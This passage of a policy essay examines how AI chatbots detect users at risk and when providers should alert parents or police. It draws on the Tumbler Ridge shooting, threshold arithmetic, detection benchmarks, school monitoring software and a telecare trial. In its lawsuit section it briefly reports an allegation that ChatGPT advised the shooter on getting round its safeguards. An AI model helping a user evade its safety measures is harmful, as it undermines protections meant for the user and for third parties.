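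There is a good case for telling most parents, because they are responsible for the child, live in the same home, and can lock away medicines or sit up with the child all night. A 14-year-old's wish for secrecy also carries less weight than an adult's, particularly in a crisis. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that some alerts would be mistaken and said it would rather alert a parent than stay silent.

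That preference is reasonable if a mistaken alert leads only to an awkward conversation, but less so if teenagers respond by hiding their distress. They can use a second account, log out, or switch to a companion app with no alerts, and they then also lose whatever protections ChatGPT applies to teenagers. Providers should therefore tell them plainly what would trigger an alert and what their parents would see.

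### A teenager who isn't safe at home

Suppose a 15-year-old girl writes that she wants to die because her father hits her. Her account is linked to his. OpenAI's reviewers see acute distress, and he gets a message on his phone.

The message doesn't quote her, but it gives him a reason to demand to know what she said. He may take her phone, read the conversation and punish her for telling. A girl whose parents would throw her out for being gay faces a similar risk, even if nobody has ever hurt her. In both cases the alert would go to the people the girl fears, and it could make a suicidal crisis more dangerous.

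Doctors and school counsellors face the same problem, and they can ask a teenager whether it is safe to involve a parent before doing so. A chatbot can ask too. If the girl says no, or if the conversation already describes abuse, reviewers should hold back the alert to the father and look for another adult, who could be a relative she names, a school counsellor, or a child protection service if she is in serious danger. When OpenAI launched the controls, it promised to use expert input in deciding how to notify parents, but a reviewer under time pressure needs a specific rule for homes like hers.

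Some teenagers will say that home is unsafe just to stop an alert to their parents. Reviewers can't check whether this is true, but they could alert a different adult, which would deal with most of the danger either way. Trusted Contact would have been a natural way to do this if OpenAI hadn't limited it to adult users. A teenager could have named an aunt or a teacher while things were calm, without having to explain why.

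Linked accounts also miss some of the teenagers who most need an adult's help. A parent who takes no interest in a child is unlikely to set up the controls, so OpenAI will have nobody to alert.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, Canada. One of the later lawsuits alleges that the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

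OpenAI staff then reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, some employees thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it, because it hadn't found what it called "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

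On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and then herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting two weeks later. In a letter to them dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible because a user could pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police. The company found the second account only after police named the killer, and then passed it on to them.

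O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated thresholds. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company didn't answer a question about exactly when it had changed its criteria. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the commitments "cold comfort". Altman later wrote to the town that he was deeply sorry OpenAI hadn't alerted the police.

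### The lawsuits and the dispute over records

Families of the victims sued OpenAI in California, where the company is based. In September 2026, school staff and students who witnessed the shooting filed another 30 lawsuits, on top of seven earlier ones, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety.

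The province filed its own suit on 21 September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province alleges reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and OpenAI's leaders refused. It also claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these allegations. The province wants damages and, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

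OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing mainly that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that it had no legal duty to report. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes the company's argument that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that the chatbot also advised her on getting round its safeguards.

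Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI takes the same position on the duty to warn in a Florida case about a 2025 university shooting. By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

OpenAI wanted the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs sealed, citing the police investigation, provincial privacy law and an American law on stored communications. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The judge ordered the release on 8 December of court papers quoting the conversations, with narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. The parties still have to settle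 how to handle the complete logs.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company asked the province's Supreme Court in October to review the order. OpenAI may have good legal grounds, but while it withholds records, nobody outside the company can judge how well it used its discretion.

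### Is a lower threshold the lesson?

OpenAI appears to have set its threshold for calling the police too high. Some of its staff wanted to call them, the company now says it would do so, and eight people are dead. Compared with those deaths, the harm of reporting one account seems tiny.

But this reasoning relies on hindsight, because everyone now reads the June conversations knowing what happened in February. The reviewers had to judge them alongside other violent conversations, most of which presumably led to nothing, and a lower threshold would have meant reporting many of those people too. O'Leary's letter doesn't give figures for how many accounts OpenAI bans for violence or how many it reports. Without those figures, one terrible case can't show where the threshold should be, because screening for rare dangers produces many false alarms.

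A call also might not have prevented the killings. Police would have heard about a teenager who had described gun violence to a chatbot, possibly without naming a target or a date. They might have checked for guns in the house and found her help, or they might have had a short conversation and left, as the campus police did with Poddar. The province's claim that one call could have been enough is plausible, but the province will have to produce evidence for it.

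Requiring a threat to be "imminent" may have been a bigger problem than the level of the threshold. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a correct prediction in June might not have met that requirement. Requiring imminence excludes early warnings, when there is still time for a gentler response than an emergency one. The new criteria no longer require a stated target or date, but they still refer to imminent violence. It might be better to keep the high threshold for emergency calls and add a slower route for serious but less urgent cases, such as referral to specialists who assess threats and can involve mental health services.

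Such a route might have suited Van Rootselaar. According to Judge Corley, she had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems. In June, OpenAI apparently chose between telling the police and banning her. It banned her, which brought her no help and meant that the company lost track of her until she had killed eight people.

Two other failures were unrelated to the threshold. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return didn't catch her. And if the company loosened its criteria before the shooting, as the letter implies, it could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned but decided not to report, which would have required no new monitoring. OpenAI says the June case would have met the new standard.

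### The privacy objection

A broad duty to report would turn private conversations into a source of tips for the police. Lior warns that it could encourage companies to watch users more closely and let governments collect and misuse what the companies find. In the United States, it might violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state. If the government needs a warrant to read someone's diary, it shouldn't be able to get the same kind of material without one by requiring companies to read users' conversations.

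People who already distrust the police would have the most reason to stop talking, and some of them badly need help. They include people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts and might be talked out of acting on them. If these people stop confiding in anyone, potential victims are also less safe.

These are strong reasons for a narrow duty, but they don't show that OpenAI was right not to tell the police in June. Software had already flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations and staff had read them, so most of the intrusion had taken place. A report would have added a serious risk of a harsh or clumsy police response, but it wouldn't have required anyone to monitor more users.

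OpenAI appeals to privacy both to keep an unreported user's conversations from the police and to keep a dead killer's conversations from the court. The first protects the user, but the second mainly protects the company, although relatives and other people the killer mentioned have an interest in privacy too. Corley's narrow redactions cover living third parties and guidance on making weapons, and leave the rest of the quoted conversations public.

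### Who should set the threshold?

OpenAI applied a standard it had written and could change without telling anyone when it decided not to report the account. Eby wants a national minimum threshold for every company, and argues that companies can't be trusted to set their own when they face no consequences for missing it. Global News notes that Canada's privacy law doesn't require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police.

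Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report some dangerous patients. Giansante thinks voluntary promises leave companies with an incentive to do nothing. Under voluntary promises, a company that reports too many users will also lose customers to one that reports none. A rule that applied to every company would remove that advantage.

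The comparison with banks also suggests that reports should go first to a specialist agency. Canadian banks send theirs to one, which analyses them before deciding what to pass to the police. Similarly, American law requires a provider that knows of child sexual abuse images to report them to a national clearing house, but doesn't require it to search for them. An agency with clinicians and threat specialists could screen reports of violent conversations in the same way, and might send a youth worker where a company could only have called the police. Altman and Canada's AI minister reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to Giansante.

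If a company faces a legal penalty for staying silent and none for a mistaken report, it will report almost everything, and the agency that receives the reports will struggle to find the serious cases. Threatening language is much more ambiguous than an illegal image or a large cash deposit. A workable law would protect a company that carefully decided not to report and recorded its reasons. It would limit each report to the facts the recipient needs, and require the company to tell the user afterwards unless that would put someone at risk. Companies should have to publish how many accounts they flag, review and report, and the agency should publish how many reports turned out to matter.

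Such rules would have to differ between countries, since ChatGPT's users live almost everywhere. The same report may lead to a social worker's visit in one country and a beating in another. Attempted suicide is still a crime in some places, and a law requiring companies to report suicidal users there would expose those users to prosecution.

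## False alarms, missed cases and where to set the threshold

A provider that alerts parents, friends or the police has to decide how likely the danger must be before it sends an alert. A lower threshold might have led OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but the number of harmless users it would also have reported depends on how accurate the detection is and how rare the danger is.

### Measures of accuracy

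Four terms are needed to work this out:

- Sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom the system flags. Machine-learning researchers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of people not in danger whom the system leaves alone.
- The base rate is the share of the monitored population that is in the danger being looked for.
- Predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are in danger. Its other name is precision.

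Someone deciding whether to phone a user's daughter about an alert mostly needs to know the predictive value, which is the chance that the alert is right. This depends on the base rate as well as the software, so a detector that works well in a psychiatric clinic can give mostly false alarms among the general public.

Plain accuracy, the share of people the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide when the danger is rare. If 15 people in 10,000 are at risk, software that never flags anyone is 99.85% accurate. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, therefore preferred balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. That software would score 50% on this measure, the same as guessing.

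### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent

The best-known base rate for chatbots comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It called this an initial analysis and warned that the figures might change materially.

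OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate, and NPR was still relying on this one in September 2026. By then ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the rate is still 0.15%, that is more than 1.5 million people a week.

This figure counts people who wrote something that looked like suicidal planning or intent, so it isn't the rate of imminent suicide attempts. Many of those people won't act that week or ever, and the figure leaves out people in danger who wrote nothing explicit. OpenAI's detection was also imperfect, and the company acknowledges that with something this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot.

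### A worked example

Suppose a provider screens 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk (OpenAI's figure of 0.15%), using software with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. These accuracy figures are invented but would be respectable for a real system.

The software flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk (90%). It also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 people (1%). Only about 12% of its 11,335 flags are correct.

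Now suppose human reviewers read every flagged conversation. They confirm 90% of the true cases and correctly dismiss 95% of the false ones.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,215 | 499 | 1,714 |
| Never confirmed | 285 | 998,001 | 998,286 |

About 71% of the confirmed alerts are right, up from 12%. But the reviewers dismissed 135 people who were at risk, on top of the 150 the software missed, so 285 were missed in total.

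The easiest way to improve the software's predictive value is to reduce false alarms. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only from 12% to 13%, while a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 57%. The base rate matters just as much. On a crisis line where a quarter of callers were at risk, 97% of the original software's alerts would be right. Only about 1.3% would be right if the provider wanted to find just the people who will attempt suicide tonight and there were 150 of them in the million.

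The calculation also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. But reviewers read the same ambiguous messages as the software and know that it flagged them. If this led them to confirm 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%, the predictive value after review would fall from 71% to 38%.

Review on this scale is also expensive. For a billion users like those in the example, the software would produce about 11 million flags a week. If each flag took five minutes to review, a provider would need nearly 24,000 full-time reviewers. The provider would therefore have a strong incentive to raise the threshold or to let software do the second check as well.

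A second automated check can remove many false alarms. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes a system in which a quick classifier picks out suspicious replies and a language model then checks them. People judged about 66% of flags correct with a simple classifier alone and 97% with the two-stage system. This is only an analogy for monitoring vulnerable users, because the system looks for risky behaviour by chatbots, such as claiming to have a body, and not for users in danger. These percentages also don't count true cases that the second check throws out.

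### What happened in a real app

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities in real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for its maker, Slingshot AI. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, a base rate of 1%.

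A language model flagged all six true cases, along with five conversations that the clinicians considered safe. Its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 99.2%, but only 54.5% of its flags were correct. With so few true cases, the real sensitivity could be as low as 54%. If a detector with the same measured accuracy screened a population with a base rate of 0.15%, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

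The study also shows how staff time can decide a threshold. The model judged each conversation four times. For a September 2025 sample of 10,000 conversations, clinicians reviewed any that the model had flagged at least once and that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. They read 276 and confirmed 45. They couldn't sustain that workload, so for a December sample of the same size the researchers required three flags out of four. The clinicians then read 68 and confirmed 35.

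That was a reasonable choice for an audit. In the September conversations with only one or two flags, the clinicians had found no case where Ash failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them. But a company that sets its threshold for live alerts by the number of reviewers it employs should say so, because hiring more reviewers could then save some of the people it misses.

### When a step is worth taking

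Detection software usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alert. A lower threshold identifies more people in danger but also produces more false alarms. In 2025, OpenAI said its content filter sometimes let through material it should have blocked, usually because the filter underestimated how serious the material was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds.

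A simple rule can help to choose a cut-off. Let p be the probability that the person is in danger, given everything known about them. Let B be the net benefit of a step if they are in danger, after subtracting what the step costs them. Let H be the harm it does if they aren't. The expected benefit is p × B, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The step is worth taking when the first is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

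Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (B + H) > H, and therefore:

p > H ÷ (B + H)

If a false alarm does as much harm as a true one does good, the danger must be more likely than not. If it does a hundredth as much harm, a probability of about 1% is enough. The values in this table are invented:

| Step | Benefit if right (B) | Harm if wrong (H) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline message | 2 | 0.02 | About 1% |
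| Message a friend the user chose | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Send the police | 40 | 60 | 60% |

A helpline message does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, so a provider can show it on weak evidence. A mistaken police visit can frighten or injure someone, so the provider needs much stronger evidence before calling the police, even though a visit might do more good in a real emergency. If the provider used a single threshold for both, it would either send police to many people who are safe or withhold a helpline number from people who could use it.

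In the worked example, 12% of the software's flags are correct, which is enough to justify a helpline message but not contacting a friend. After human review, the figure is 71%, which is enough to justify contacting the friend.

The probability used to justify a step has to be the probability of the danger that step is meant to prevent. A police visit is meant for people in immediate danger, so the 71% probability that someone shows signs of planning or intent doesn't by itself justify one. If one in ten of those showing signs were in immediate danger, and review didn't distinguish them from the rest, only about 7% of the confirmed alerts would concern an emergency.

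The rule also compares each step only with doing nothing. If messaging a friend is possible, contacting the police has to be worth the additional harm compared with messaging the friend. On the invented figures, contacting the police adds 20 to the benefit and 55 to the harm, so the probability needed rises from 60% to 73%. This is a numerical way of asking which step is the least intrusive effective means.

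When a chatbot is unsure how likely a user is to come to harm, the most useful step is often to find out more. Asking whether the user has a plan for tonight does very little harm, and the answer may be enough to rule out calling the police or to justify it. But a small step can do more harm when it is repeated, as when a chatbot keeps recommending a helpline number.

### What the rule leaves out

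The rule resembles the balance step of the proportionality test and shares its main weakness, which is that somebody has to supply the numbers. It also doesn't account for rights. The system may correctly detect suicidal intent in the man with terminal cancer who asks about assisted dying, but alerting his family could still do him more harm than good. B would then be negative, and the alert would be unjustified at any probability. Even where B is positive, a competent adult's objection should count as a reason to respect his choice, not just as an increase in H.

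Error rates can differ between groups too. Suppose the software's specificity is 99% for most users but 97% for people who write in a second language or joke darkly about death. The second group would get false alarms at three times the rate. With the same base rate and sensitivity, only about 4% of their flags would be right, so the same alert would justify less action for them. A mistake can also do more harm to some groups, such as people with good reason to fear the police.

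Developers can check for such differences only if their tests include enough people from each group. Thomas and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, against four clinicians on 100 transcripts from a German crisis chat service for young people. They included only female users, partly because over 85% of the service's contacts were female. That made sense for a small study, but developers can't tell from the results how well the model would do with boys or older men.

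Human review intrudes on people's privacy, which the predictive value doesn't measure. In the worked example, reviewers read the conversations of 9,985 people who weren't at risk. They dismissed about 9,500 of these cases without an alert, but had still read what those people wrote. A provider could reduce the intrusion by hiding names and showing reviewers only the relevant passages first. That might make reviewers less accurate, since a threat can look different in context, so they should be able to ask for more text, with a record of who asked and why.

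### How well language models detect suicide risk

Recent models are good at recognising a danger that someone states plainly. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models in 200 simulated conversations. The simulated patients described suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, drug or alcohol misuse, several of these, or none. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 98.96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 had the best score on handling risk, 96.11.

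The model configurations averaged 99.8 on clinical judgement but only 79.9 on exploring the risk, which includes asking about relevant circumstances. Scores on exploring the risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. A monitoring assistant that recognises distress but doesn't explore it has less information on which to base an alert.

People who only hint at suicide are harder to detect. In a 2025 pilot study, Keskin gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 60 short statements at three levels of risk. The model responded consistently to signs of imminent danger and to most milder signs. But when someone wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen, the model explained the biology of dying and offered no help. This was one failure by an older model in a small test, and Keskin didn't check whether a second person would code the replies the same way.

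Models can also mistake general distress for suicidal thoughts. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* reports that GPT-4o mini, first tried on a few pieces of teenagers' typing without examples, didn't clearly separate suicide-related language from signs of depression or anxiety. For the main test, the researchers used instructions with eight labelled examples to address this.

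Stamatis and colleagues report that one Ash user had told the chatbot about a code of shapes and colours, in which red meant being about to act. The separate safety classifier missed later messages written only in the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. It could do so because it had the user's earlier explanation, which is an advantage of keeping a record of what users say.

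*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. It compared a model trained on Arabic transcripts with one trained on English translations of the same calls. The English model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and raised six false alarms among the 42 others. The Arabic model found 12 and raised three false alarms. If missing a high-risk caller is much worse than checking on someone unnecessarily, the English model looks better. But with only 18 high-risk calls, each one changes the share found by more than five percentage points, so the results can't show which model is more accurate.

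Experts don't always agree on the level of risk either. In *K-Bench*, pairs of clinicians who read the same transcript chose the same level of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. They agreed far more often on whether the model had shown sound clinical judgement. A company can therefore measure fairly well whether its chatbot replied sensibly, but it has a much less reliable standard for telling "high" risk from "moderate", and alerts often depend on that distinction.

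Most tests also include a far higher proportion of people at risk than a provider would see. In *K-Bench*, 160 of the 200 simulated patients had at least one active risk. Thomas and colleagues chose equal numbers of low, moderate, high and very high-risk cases. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) gave simulated users one of four risk levels, from none to immediate, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These designs are sensible, because a random sample would need thousands of conversations to include enough dangerous ones. But a provider can't tell from a high score on such a test how many alerts would be false in ordinary use.

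### Missed alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

A system with a good model can also fail to send alerts. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections OpenAI launched in August. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also failed to suggest crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have.

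Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. The testers were pretending, so OpenAI's reviewers may have recognised some of the conversations as tests. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including some whose products it tests, but says they have no control over its results.

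If alerts depend on an account's history, OpenAI may have designed them that way to reduce false alarms, since a pattern is better evidence than one message. But a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time would then get less protection. Before these tests, the Youth AI Safety Institute had pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how often the system failed to send an alert or how long alerts took to arrive. Parents need both figures to know how much they can rely on the system.

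### Laws that require "evidence-based" detection

Nearly a dozen American states now require companies that run companion chatbots to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and direct users to crisis services, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* for the Future of Privacy Forum. Several of these laws require "evidence-based methods". State attorneys general usually enforce them, and people can also sue in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington.

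It is hard to know what would satisfy the phrase, because the laws don't define it. They also don't define terms such as "suicidal ideation", which could cover anything from a passing wish not to wake up to a plan to attempt suicide that night. Connecticut's law instead requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in responding, which isn't obviously clearer. None of the laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

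Evidence that a detector works in one setting also may not apply in another. Hanson knows of no widely validated method for predicting, outside clinical settings, who will try to harm themselves. A company could point to a published test with excellent results, but the test might have used a different model, or a population in which most people were at risk. Even a method supported by good evidence can produce seven false alarms for each true one, as in the worked example. A court would have to decide whether that was good enough, and the law sets no error rate to compare it with.

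From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year on instances in which they detected suicidal thoughts. In the worked example, which has 1,500 real cases, a company that counted software flags would report 11,335, while one that counted only confirmed alerts would report 1,714. The state couldn't tell from either figure how many people the company missed. Unless companies count the same thing, the state could also mistake a change in threshold for a change in the number of suicidal users.

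Hanson also describes a conflict with privacy law. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers by algorithm, so a chatbot's conclusion that someone may be suicidal can itself be protected data. The act then restricts what companies may do with a conclusion that another law requires them to draw. Oregon makes this harder by also requiring companies to detect "intent", which they often have to infer from indirect signs.

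Legislators could make the requirement more precise by telling companies to have clinicians check a random sample of conversations, as Stamatis and colleagues did, and to publish the sensitivity and predictive value for each kind of response. Companies would still disagree about the right threshold, but outsiders could see which one each company had chosen. The sample would have to be large, and clinicians would have to read private conversations, so companies should ask users for permission first. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, which would make the results less representative.

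### False alarms in American schools

For years, schools have used software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Gaggle, one of the larger providers, monitored about six million students in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to Fortune (2025).

The error rates of school monitoring software are mostly unknown because companies keep them private. One exception is Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained records under a public records law. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle sent the district over 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 caused by homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

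A predictive value of about a third might be acceptable if staff responded to alerts only by checking discreetly. But the records don't show how many students in danger the software missed, and officials may have disagreed with students about which alerts mattered. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In 2025, current and former students sued the district, alleging unconstitutional surveillance.

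Alerts can involve a large share of a school's students. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an Associated Press investigation reprinted by Value the Markets, found that about 10% of students in Vancouver, Washington, had a Gaggle alert in one year. At an arts school there, it was about one in four. A counsellor at another school in the district welcomed even mild alerts because they gave her a chance to get to know students she hadn't met.

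Those alerts also leave records, so even a correct alert can harm a student if the record later exposes what they wrote. During the same investigation, reporters accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents through a records request. Newsday reports that the documents had no password protection, so anyone with the link could have read them.

The consequences are much worse when an alert leads to the involvement of police or a hospital. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led the authorities to use a state law allowing involuntary mental health examinations in 72 cases. Some of those students may have been in serious danger. But Lurye quotes Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, as saying that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. We can't tell from the number of examinations alone how many were justified.

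In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates who had been teasing her about her tan. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at another school.

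Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". A teacher who had read the rest of the chat might well have done so. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law applies regardless of how likely a threat is to be real, so it sets a threshold close to zero for one of the most intrusive responses available.

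## Whether monitoring and intervention protect people

An accurate alert helps someone only if what follows leaves them better off than they would have been without it. Checking this is the suitability step of the proportionality test. The strongest evidence usually comes from a randomised trial, where people are randomly assigned to get the measure or not, so the groups should differ in little else.

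### The ATTILA trial

ATTILA, an English trial, tested whether technology helps people with dementia live at home for longer. It covered telecare (alarms and sensors linked to a response service) and simpler aids such as medication reminders. In *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?*, Leroi, Woolham and colleagues (2013) describe a plan to recruit 500 people and follow them for 104 weeks. The main outcomes were the time until someone moved permanently into a care home and whether the equipment was worth its cost.

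Everyone in the trial had their needs assessed. One group then received whatever equipment they were found to need. The other group could have only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors, a key safe and a pendant alarm. The trial therefore compared a lot of technology with a little, so it can't show how people would have managed with none.

Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, report results for 495 people with an average age of 81, of whom 200 went into care during the follow-up. The main result is a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which people in the two groups entered care. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 favours the full package.

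The unadjusted ratio was 0.75. But by chance, the people with the full package had started out slightly better at everyday tasks, which itself helps to keep people out of care. After adjustment for this difference, the ratio was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.12), so the data are compatible with anything from a 37% lower rate of entering care to a 12% higher one.

Howard and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in care home entry from 50% to 35% over two years, or a hazard ratio of about 0.62. The result more or less rules out a benefit that large, but the equipment could still have a smaller one.

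The reasons for entering care and the serious incidents give a more mixed picture:

| Number of people who | Full package (248) | Basic package (247) |
|---|---|---|
| Entered care because they couldn't manage everyday tasks | 14 | 29 |
| Entered care because of wandering | 5 | 13 |
| Entered care because of safety concerns | 12 | 4 |
| Had a fall recorded as a serious incident | 86 | 88 |
| Had a serious incident related to behaviour | 5 | 16 |
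| Died while still living at home | 41 | 48 |

The two groups had almost the same number of people with serious falls. This is expected, because a fall detector can't prevent falls. It might shorten the time people spend on the floor afterward, but these figures don't measure that.

The row on safety concerns is more worrying. Howard and colleagues suggest that the full package may have made families more aware of dangers, leading some people to move sooner. Older people in earlier studies feared that sensors would provide the evidence for such a move. But the numbers are small, and with this many comparisons a few will differ by chance. The same caution applies to the rows that favour the full package.

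Howard and colleagues also measured quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less. By their own ratings, people with the full package had 0.105 fewer of these over two years, or about 38 days of full health. Carers' ratings on their behalf showed no difference. Many of the participants' own ratings were missing, and the analysis didn't adjust for differences between the groups at the start, so this is weak evidence of harm, but neither set of ratings suggests that people felt better with more equipment.

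The full package didn't save money either. Its equipment cost an average of £322 per person, compared with £214 for the basic package, and total spending on health and social care didn't differ significantly between the two.

### Why the equipment may have done so little

Many people didn't get equipment that matched their needs. Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in the full report of the trial, *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home*, that the quality of the assessments varied and that homes didn't always get the package they were randomly assigned. In *Differences in assistive technology installed for people with dementia living at home*, Curnow, Rush and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 451 participants and found that whether someone lived alone, and how much support a carer gave, influenced the choice of equipment more strongly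 than the person's level of risk or cognitive impairment.

Some of that is sensible, because an alarm on the front door is little use if nobody is near enough to respond. But Curnow and colleagues think the choices also reflected what carers needed for themselves. Better matching might produce better results, although ATTILA can't show that it would, because the trial tested the service that English councils actually provided.

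*Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021) looked at what happened inside the homes. A fieldworker spent 208 hours with ten people who had dementia and ten of their carers, all from the group with the full package. The names in the paper are pseudonyms.

Violet Draper had a pendant that was supposed to detect falls, but she often forgot to wear it or took it off in the evening. When she fell, it didn't go off, and she chose not to press the button because she "did not want to be a bother". Her son got her a wrist version and reminded her every day to press the button if she fell. A few months later she broke her leg. The detector failed again, but this time she pressed the button and help came. The device did protect her in the end, after a great deal of work by her son.

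Others rejected equipment or found their own use for it. Lillian Campbell tore out the cable of the sensor under her mattress, and her son responded with something more intrusive, buying cameras and watching the downstairs rooms from his own living room. Sam Brown had a device that detected motion and played a recording of his daughter reminding him to lock the front door. The recording annoyed the rest of the household, so he switched it off but left the device in place, where seeing it was enough to remind him.

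Equipment that works can also restrict someone. William Anansi's daughter hoped that a GPS tracker would let him go out when he liked. One day he left without telling her, and the call centre found him at a market where he often went for Caribbean food. She phoned repeatedly until he answered, and told him to come home. The tracker had located him, as the family intended, but he was having lunch and was in no danger.

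### Other trials and newer equipment

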